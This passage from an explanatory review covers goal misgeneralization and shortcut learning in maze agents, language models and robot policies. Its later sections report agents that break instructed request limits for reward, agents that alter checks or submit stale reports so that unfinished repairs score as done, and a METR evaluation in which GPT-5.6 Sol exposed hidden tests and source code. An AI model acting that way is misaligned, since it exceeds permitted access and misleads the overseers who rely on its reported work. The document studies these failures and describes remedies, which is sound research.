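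The other combinations failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. Level replay can only reuse levels it has already sampled, so it can't help if none of them are distinguishing. ACCEL can in principle create distinguishing levels, but the edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary level into one. When the researchers allowed edits that did, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even without any distinguishing levels in the original mix. A designer still has to choose which edits to allow, and might not think to include moving the cheese.

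In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom earns a high return there by chance. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 0.8 but the agent has never earned more than 0.3. If it still earns 0.3, its estimated regret is zero although its true regret is 0.5, so the adversary passes over a level the agent needs to train on. ACCEL's greater freedom seems to have made this worse by letting it move further toward the wrong levels.

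### Preferences that survive a second stage of training

Developers often train an agent on one task and then on another, so what it learned first can affect the mixture it ends up with. Brown and Young studied this in 8 by 8 mazes. They trained 12 agents, each to reach an object of one colour (black, red or blue) and one shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They then trained copies of each agent again, each copy with one of the eight black or red objects as its goal. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. The two stages produced the 108 agents in their main analysis. Agents from mazes that also contained a distractor, a worthless second object, brought the total to 298.

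In the test, Brown and Young placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if any. They used every pair of 24 objects, which gives 276 test environments, and ran 100 attempts in each. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that none of the training goals had.

The researchers summarized each agent's choices by giving every object a score and applying the logistic choice rule, with b = 1, to the difference between two objects' scores. Under this rule, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should choose A over C 88% of the time, because each gap in score is 1 and the two gaps add up to 2. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of these held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This figure covers all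 298 agents and excludes pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points.

Training never rewarded consistency between pairs of objects, so the agents could have behaved much more erratically. But each frequency is an average over 100 mazes, so it may not distinguish an agent that weighs the two objects in every maze from one that goes to whichever is easier to reach.

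Brown and Young measured how much an agent values a feature, such as "red", by averaging the agent's scores over all objects with that feature. Which feature mattered more depended on more than the training goal. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Of all the features, the cross shape had the most influence and black, the colour of the walls, had the least.

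A second stage of training added new preferences without removing the old ones. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, but also came to prefer crosses. If the designer wanted an agent that seeks red crosses, this agent has a mixture of intended and unintended preferences. The second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds, so nothing in that stage trained the agent to stop seeking them.

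The order of the two training stages can change the final agent considerably when the goals share a feature, though it had no strong effect when they did not. An agent that learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The existing preference for red had inhibited the learning of the new shape.

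The learning curves suggest that this inhibition occurs because an agent that already earns nearly the full reward by going to red things has little to gain from learning about crosses. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some sequences it didn't drop at all, because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the random seed alone can change which object an agent prefers, so a comparison between individual agents, such as the one involving the red diamond, is weak evidence by itself. The averages over many sequences show the same patterns and are more convincing.

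### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also introduce latent policy gradients, a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten latent numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change them.

The method describes an object by a list φ of ten entries, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. The ten latent numbers form a list w, and the value of the object is

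v = φ · Sw

where S is a table of numbers that lets the agent learn some features faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. In the simplest case, S changes nothing, and the value of a red cross is w_red + w_cross.

The choice rule turns values into probabilities. In a maze with objects A and B, the probability that the agent reaches A first is

P(A) = exp(v_A) / (1 + exp(v_A) + exp(v_B))

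The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

The simulated training objective for a maze with only the goal is

J = P + τ h(P)

where P is the probability of reaching the goal and h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P). The function h is largest at P = 0.5, so a larger τ makes the simulated agent less reliable. For each stage, the method takes 100 small steps that increase J. The second stage begins with the latent numbers that the first stage produced.

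The size of each step is proportional to (1 − τv) P(1 − P), which shrinks to zero as the goal's value v approaches 1/τ. The latent numbers then stop changing. Suppose 1/τ is 2, all latent numbers start at zero and S changes nothing. Training on a red cross then raises the latent numbers for red and cross equally until they add up to 2. The table gives the result for four training sequences.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
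| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, a red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because the agent values red. The second stage needs to add only 1 more unit, which is split equally between red and cross. Red ends up higher than after training on the red cross alone, cross ends up lower, and diamond keeps its value. Given a red ring and a blue cross, this agent would go to the red ring in 73% of the attempts in which it reached either, while an agent trained only on the red cross would have no preference. The model reproduces the persistence, the inhibition and the effect of order.

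Now suppose the goal is a red cross and the maze also contains a distractor, a red plus. Increasing the value of red makes both objects more attractive, so it helps only if the agent would otherwise have reached neither. Once the agent nearly always reaches one of them, the value of red hardly changes, while the value of cross rises and that of plus falls. In this model, then, the agent learns the goal's other feature when a distractor shares the shortcut feature, just as a CoinRun agent learns about the coin when the coin is moved.

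Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a common starting value for the latent numbers, 57 quantities in total, to the choices of all 298 agents. The fitted S accounts for the difference between the red cross and the red diamond. If the latent numbers start at zero, training assigns about 67% of the red cross's value to its shape, but only about 44% of the red diamond's.

They measured error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual outcomes, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They also tested whether a model fitted only to agents trained in one stage could predict the choices of agents trained in two.

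| Model | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted to one-stage agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, but treats all stages as simultaneous | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, but uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Feature values fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.125 | – |
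| Object values fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 | – |

Ignoring the earlier training stage makes the model's predictions much worse, so an agent's last training goal alone predicts its preferences poorly. Ignoring the order of the stages makes little difference when the model is fitted to all agents. Order does have an effect, but it is small overall, and the researchers acknowledge that their model may not fully capture it.

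The last two rows show the best that two kinds of model could achieve. A model that adds a value for colour to a value for shape can't get below 0.125, even with separate values for every agent, whereas a model with a separate value for each object can reach 0.092. So the agents mostly behave as if they add up values for colour and shape, but some of their preferences are for particular combinations.

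All the agents used the same network design, the same algorithm and the same kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. In other networks, different features may be easy to learn. To use the method, someone must also list the relevant features in advance, which is much easier for coloured shapes than for a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

### Runs that split between strategies

Latent policy gradients predict a single outcome for each training sequence, but identical training can lead to two very different agents. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) trained recurrent networks to choose repeatedly between two levers. The first lever always gave a reward of 0. The second lever's average reward was fixed within each episode but varied between episodes, with a mean of −1. A network could try the second lever for a while and then keep choosing whichever was better,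 or it could always choose the first.

Whether it is better to explore the uncertain lever or ignore it depends on how much the lever varies between episodes, how noisy its rewards are and how long an episode lasts. Lange and Sprekeler calculated the boundary at which both strategies earn the same reward. Close to this boundary, on the side where exploring should be slightly better, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their initial conditions. Some never touched the uncertain lever, and the others explored it to varying degrees. Far from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved similarly.

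Because of this split, the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from results pooled across networks. Their figures are averages over 100 episodes for each network, so we can't tell from them whether any network explored in some episodes but not in others. The alternative to learning here is a fixed rule, which isn't a shortcut in the usual sense because it is the best strategy under some conditions.

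The calculated returns may explain why the networks split. Near the boundary, a policy that explores only briefly earns less than either main strategy, because it loses reward while exploring and doesn't learn enough to make up the loss. Training therefore tends to push a network towards one of the two main strategies. When the task and the shortcut require the same actions in training, every combination of the two earns the same reward, so training doesn't push the agent towards either one. This may be why a single agent can still have a mixture of the two after training, like the mouse that seeks both the cheese and the corner.

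A second experiment by Lange and Sprekeler shows that one network can also contain several strategies. The network explored a grid with a small reward in a fixed place and larger rewards in places that changed between episodes. Networks trained on long episodes learned to find a larger reward and return to it repeatedly. When too little time remained for another trip, they went to the small reward instead. In this experiment, training rewarded switching strategies according to the time remaining. Networks trained on short episodes learned only to go to the small reward, and they did comparatively badly when they had more time.

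### Why agents may learn shortcuts first

Langosco and colleagues did not separately test the two factors that they expect to favour shortcuts, simpler features and more frequent feedback.

In CoinRun, moving right is a much simpler strategy than going to the coin. It can work without any information about the coin, whereas going to the coin requires the network to detect it and compare its position with the agent's. Early in training, a network that can't yet recognize the coin can still earn more reward by moving right more often.

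More frequent feedback might explain why the agent in Keys and Chests learned to collect keys. Although its training mazes contained half as many keys as chests, every chest it opens requires a key, so it collects at least as many keys as it opens chests, and it gets each key before the chest it opens. Langosco and colleagues also point to earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy for it. They compare this to evolution, which produced humans who care about food and love more than about the number of their descendants.

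If an agent learns a shortcut first, the inhibition that Brown and Young found could explain why some of the shortcut remains. The agent already earns most of the reward, so training does less to strengthen the intended task. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which easily learned features suppress the learning of others.

This explanation works best for a shortcut that never reduces the agent's reward in training. If the shortcut reduces reward even a little, longer training should gradually remove it, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer ordinary training was only slightly more reliable in the game with the dish. The loss may have been too small or too rare to matter within that time.

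It is also unclear whether the order of learning matters. Brown and Young chose the order of the goals themselves, so simplicity didn't determine which feature their agents learned first. The model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' preferences almost as well as the full model. Agents may therefore keep a shortcut mainly because training rewarded it at some point, whether or not they learned it first.

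## Mixtures in language-model and robot agents

The CoinRun and maze agents began training with random parameters, so they had to learn every behaviour from reward. A language model is first pretrained to continue a wide range of text, so it can already answer a question, refuse it or write code when reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can then raise the reward just by making some of these behaviours more common. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* cites a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, which suggests that reinforcement learning may mainly strengthen reasoning abilities a model already has.

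### How reinforcement learning reweights existing policies

Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of N fixed policies. Given a prompt x, it produces the response y with probability

π(y | x) = w₁ π₁(y | x) + … + w_N π_N(y | x)

Each wᵢ is the probability that the model responds as policy i, so the weights add up to 1. This mixture is a switch with a random gate that picks one policy for each response.

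The paper works out what happens if reinforcement learning changes only the weights. It writes each weight as wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ), where the ηᵢ are adjustable numbers. If policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ in training, and the whole mixture currently earns R = Σⱼ wⱼ rⱼ, then training changes ηᵢ at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − R)

A policy's weight grows if the policy earns more reward than the current average, and larger weights change faster. As a result, the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one shrinks to zero, and if two policies tie for the highest reward, the gap between their weights grows in favor of the one that started with more.

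The intended task and a shortcut tie in this way when no training situation distinguishes them. Suppose the shortcut starts with a weight of 0.6, the intended task with 0.3, and a policy that always fails with 0.1. By the time the failing policy has dropped to about 1%, the shortcut has about 79% and the intended task 20%, although both earned the same reward throughout. The paper does not establish whether the weaker of two tied policies eventually disappears. In this model, a language model's tendencies before reinforcement learning can determine which of two equally rewarded behaviours dominates afterwards.

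### Twenty policies in one model

The researchers tested this idea by building a mixture on purpose. They took multiple-choice questions and put one of six unrelated labels, A to F, in front of each. They then defined 20 policies, one for every way of choosing three labels out of six. Each policy answers correctly under its three labels and refuses to answer under the others. Every response also includes the policy's name, so readers can tell which policy produced it.

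Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model, learned these policies through supervised fine-tuning, by imitating 13,506 example responses. Afterwards, it used many policies, and none of them dominated.

Reinforcement learning then used 4,800 prompts labelled A, D or F and rewarded each correct answer. Only the policy named ADF answers under all three labels. Nine of the others answer under two of them, nine under one, and BCE under none. As the formula predicts, the probability of ADF rose towards 1. Accuracy under A, D and F rose to roughly 60%, while accuracy under B, C and E fell to zero. The training reward rose steadily and did not reflect the drop under B, C and E.

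A smaller experiment shows that question difficulty does not explain the model's failure on the other questions. It used identical questions under two labels, A and B, and two policies: "Alice", which answers under A and refuses under B, and "Bob", which does the reverse. Training on label A raised accuracy under that label from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65.1%, and reduced accuracy under label B from 40% to zero. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

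Another experiment fine-tuned a model on examples from three policies, which answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 and supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples respectively. The researchers then trained the model on questions labelled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward on these questions because both answer them, but after training the model used the 2025 policy 81% of the time. This fits the prediction that the policy with the larger starting weight pulls ahead. Further training on 2026 questions raised its use of the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout, because none of the policies answered them.

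The results are clean partly because the policies have names. The opening words "I am Alice" determine which policy the model follows, so reinforcement learning only has to change how often the model writes that name. The researchers also tried unnamed policies that differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. After training under label B, the model always reasoned in Chinese under that label, but under label A it occasionally went back to English and, rarely, answered correctly. The researchers present their models as proof that such failures are possible, not as evidence that ordinary language models consist of separate policies like these. They also inferred the policies from the model's responses, without examining its activations.

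### Cues that trigger a tool

In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the shortcut formed during reinforcement learning and was not installed beforehand. It formed because an irrelevant cue in the prompt coincided with the need for a tool. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. Each run used a single cue. In some runs, every factual question carried a cue that suggested searching, and in others, every mathematics problem carried a cue that suggested programming, such as the header of a code notebook.

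To measure how much the agent relied on a cue, they gave it the same mathematics problems with and without the cue and subtracted one search rate from the other:

ΔSearch = search rate with the cue − search rate without it

Searching doesn't help with these problems, so a positive difference indicates a shortcut. Before reinforcement learning, no cue raised the search rate by more than 0.4 percentage points. The table shows the differences after training, in percentage points. The last two columns come from agents that also received a penalty for unnecessary tool calls.

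| Cue attached to factual questions in training | Problems like those in training | School mathematics | Problems like those in training, with penalty | School mathematics, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line resembling a web-index entry | +19.9 | +39.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction to put the final answer between tags | +21.7 | +9.5 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| The tag "REFERENCE" | +7.7 | +20.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

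The programming cues had no comparable effect. They raised the use of Python on factual questions by 5.2 points at most, and agents trained without any cue showed differences of up to 5.3 points.

Yang and colleagues think the agent had to become good at using a tool before a cue could trigger its use. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics problems stayed between 45% and 50%. They swapped the cues to separate the effect of competence from that of the cues' meaning. Programming cues on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on the mathematics problems did not lead to unnecessary use of Python. A strong shortcut therefore formed only where the agent was improving and the cue suited the tool.

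The effect of the cue's meaning fits the idea that reinforcement learning builds on what a model already knows, since pretraining presumably linked web indexes with searching. The evidence about competence is weaker because the factual and mathematical tasks differ in many other ways and each condition had only one training run. If competence is the cause, training on the mathematics problems until accuracy improves should also let the programming cues form shortcuts.

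The researchers also varied how reliably the cue predicted the need for search. They used the instruction about answer tags as the cue and changed the share of training questions containing it that needed a search.

| Share of cue-bearing questions that called for search | ΔSearch, problems like those in training | ΔSearch, school mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
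| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut largely vanishes below 80%. At 80%, the agent still learned the shortcut even though one cue-bearing question in five was a distinguishing situation. In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference. This may be because an agent that searches unnecessarily loses nothing if it then solves the problem. The threshold is uncertain because it comes from one cue and one training run for each share, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether it holds elsewhere.

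A correct answer earns 1 point, and the penalty subtracts 0.5 points for each tool call that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges unnecessary. The judge sees the question, the tool and what the agent entered into it. Developers don't have to know which cue is misleading, because the penalty applies to any unneeded call. The penalty removed almost all of the cue's effect without reducing accuracy. But these search rates come from mathematics problems, where an agent that had stopped searching would look just as good. A fuller test would also check that the agent still searches when a factual question requires it.

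### Tasks that reward breaking a limit

An unnecessary search earns nothing extra, but Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied tasks in which the unwanted behaviour earns more than the intended one. In the "API" tasks, an agent completes jobs by computing locally or sending requests to an external service. The instructions limit the total number of requests, but the tools let the agent send more. The reward measures the work done, so extra requests can increase it. Shen checked that the agent could complete each task within the limit, and that some way of exceeding the limit earned more than any way of respecting it.

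Training favours exceeding the limit, so this is a case of a misspecified reward, though Shen calls it a shortcut. For comparison, Shen created ordinary versions of the tasks with the same jobs and reward but a limit high enough to permit the extra requests.

Shen then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on the task reward alone. Conflict tasks, the ones with a tight limit, made up 25% of the training for one copy and all of it for the other. Both copies received the same amount of training. Shen tested them on 24 new tasks of each kind, twice with a tight limit and twice with a high one. In the "Allocation" tasks, the agent distributes a limited resource over several periods. A profitable violation is an attempt that breaks the limit and earns more than any permitted attempt could.

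| Result | API, 25% conflict | API, 100% conflict | Allocation, 25% conflict | Allocation, 100% conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profitable violations, tight limit | 18.8% | 81.3% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Completed without any violation, tight limit | 70.8% | 16.7% | 47.9% | 8.3% |
| Work done, tight limit | 0.740 | 0.945 | 0.476 | 0.494 |
| Work done, high limit | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.684 | 0.668 |

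Both API agents did nearly all the work when the limit was high, but an agent that ignored every limit would do just as well. Comparing their work under the high and tight limits is more informative because the tasks were otherwise identical. The agent trained on 25% conflict tasks did 0.999 of the work under the high limit and 0.740 under the tight one, so the limit clearly influenced it. It also broke the tight limit for profit in 9 of 48 attempts, so the same policy sometimes respected the limit and sometimes broke it. The agent trained only on conflict tasks did almost as much work under the tight limit as under the high one, so the limit had little influence on it.

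This mixture didn't last when Shen continued training with 25% conflict tasks. After 128 updates, the agent committed profitable violations in 97.9% of API attempts and 83.3% of Allocation attempts. The earlier API result was also close to the model's rate before training, which was 12.5%. The smaller share of conflict tasks seems to have only slowed the change. This makes sense because the ordinary tasks never reward an agent for respecting a tight limit, so they don't counteract the conflict tasks.

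Shen's remedy subtracts 1 point from the reward if the agent breaks a limit at any time during an attempt. If this penalty exceeds the extra reward from breaking the limit, the best permitted strategy earns more than the best strategy that breaks it. In a separate API comparison, an agent trained with the penalty from the start committed no profitable violations and completed 91.7% of tasks without any violation, compared with 25.0% for an agent trained without the penalty.

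The penalty worked less well on an agent that had already learned to break limits. After further training with the penalty, the agent still exceeded the API limit in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 for a copy trained further without it. Brown and Young's maze agents likewise kept old preferences through a second stage of training. Shen tested one trained policy per condition, so the exact percentages might differ in other runs, but the differences between the API agents are large.

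### Solving and cheating in the same model

In the API tasks, the reward correctly measures the work. In Shen's "Validation" tasks, the agent has to repair software and publish evidence that the repair works, and the reward depends on the published report. The agent can raise its score by changing the checks or submitting an outdated report. After training, it broke the rules in a way that raised its score in all 48 attempts, up from 1 in 48 before. A separate measure of actual repairs fell from 0.926 to 0.208, even in the versions with wider permissions.

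This is exploiting a scorer, because the agent gets credit for work it hasn't done. The agent that searches because of a metadata line is instead following a spurious cue. It gets no undeserved credit, and the habit remains only because the cue was once reliable. The two problems also require different tests. A tester can detect reliance on a cue by removing it or attaching it to the wrong kind of question. To measure the real ability of an agent that exploits a scorer, the tester has to fix the scoring flaw and see whether the agent solves the task instead.

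The same problem affects the measurement of some of the most capable models. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) that the model completes half the time. The test included over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

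METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
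| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks without cheating, and counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts seems fairer, but then METR has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The model evidently solves some tasks and cheats on others, but the test can't show what it would have done on those long tasks if it couldn't cheat.

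METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, a cheating rate describes the model only under particular test conditions, just as the share of coins a CoinRun agent collects depends on where the tester puts them. A tester could vary the wording while keeping the task the same to see whether the model switches between solving and cheating.

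### Robots that follow the instruction or the scenery

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, studied robot models that receive camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. These models learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but they can learn a mixture for the same reason reinforcement-learning agents can. If each instruction always comes with its own scenery, the robot can perform every demonstrated task using only the scenery.

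The researchers write the intended policy as π(A | U, T) and the shortcut policy as π(A | U, Z), where A is the action, T is the task named in the instruction, U is the visual information needed to perform that task, and Z is an irrelevant visual cue. In training, task 1 always appears with cue 1 and task 2 with cue 2. The test swaps the cues, so each task appears with the cue that accompanied the other task in training. The shortcut rate is the percentage of these swapped trials in which the robot attempts the task that was paired with the cue in training.

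In one experiment, a real robot had to put a cup on the left or the right. In training, the cup's colour matched the side, and in a harder version the background did too. Gerigk and colleagues trained one policy for each condition and ran 40 crossed trials with each policy. They used two models, SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1, which differ in the pretrained network that processes images and text.

| Model and cue | Completed the instructed task | Attempted the task the cue suggested | Neither |
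| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA, cup colour | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| SmolVLA-V1, cup colour | 23 | 7 | 10 |
| SmolVLA, cup colour and background | 19 | 11 | 10 |
| SmolVLA-V1, cup colour and background | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The policies in the middle two rows are mixtures, since each followed the instruction in some trials and the cue in others. Both models were trained on the same demonstrations, but making the cue stronger increased its influence on them to very different degrees, so the training data alone don't determine the mixture.

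In a simulated version, the cue was the camera angle, and the researchers trained each model three times. At the largest difference in angle, the shortcut rate was 99% for the model π0 and zero for SmolVLA. But SmolVLA completed the instructed task in only 10% of crossed trials, so a low shortcut rate doesn't mean that a robot follows instructions. A third model had an average shortcut rate of 17%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. One run near 50% and two near zero would produce such figures, so the average doesn't show that each run learned to depend slightly on the cue.

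### What happens inside the robot models

The language-model experiments measured only behaviour. (METR could also read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works, but this is text the model produces and not its activations.) Gerigk and colleagues also examined the activations from which their robot models compute movements. They first recorded the average activations for each of the two training combinations. For a crossed situation with activations h, they then calculated the action margin:

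m = (distance from h to the average for the instructed task − distance from h to the average for the cue) / (distance between the two averages)

The margin is −1 if the activations match those for the instructed task, +1 if they match those for the cue, and 0 if they are equally far from both. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, those with a higher margin tended to have a higher shortcut rate (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Testers can calculate the margin from the first image of each demonstration without running the robot, so it could serve as an early warning.

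To find out where each influence enters, the researchers took three of the models and, one layer at a time, stopped the part that computes movements from reading either the image or the instruction, then measured how the margin changed. In the early layers, the image pushed the activations towards the cue. In later layers, the instruction could pull them back towards the right task, strongly in SmolVLA and weakly or not at all in the models that tended to follow the cue. The same network therefore contains both influences, and the outcome depends on how well the later layers correct the earlier ones. These interventions show effects on the margin, which is only indirect evidence of what the robot does.

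Gerigk and colleagues used this finding to design a remedy called task scrubbing. During training, a small additional network is trained to identify the task from the visual features alone, while the visual layers are trained to prevent it from doing so. The visual features keep changing as a result, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide to the task. In the simulated test, π0's shortcut rate fell from 99% to zero, and its success in crossed trials rose from zero to 48%. Another model, π0.5, kept a shortcut rate of about 90% in one of three runs. The researchers chose the scrubbing strength for each model using results from crossed trials, which developers who don't know the cue couldn't do.

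Probes trained after scrubbing could still identify the task from the visual features. The robots had stopped following the cue even though their networks still encoded it.

The researchers also compared how far the activations move when the instruction changes and when the cue changes. They call the instruction's share of the total the "language share", which runs from 0 to 1, like a mixing weight. As an alternative to scrubbing, they trained models with a penalty for attending to the image, which raised the language share above 0.9 in every model they tested. Yet π0 followed the cue in 68% of crossed trials and π0.5 in 79%. A tester who treated the language share as the weight on the instruction would have wrongly concluded that these robots mostly followed instructions.
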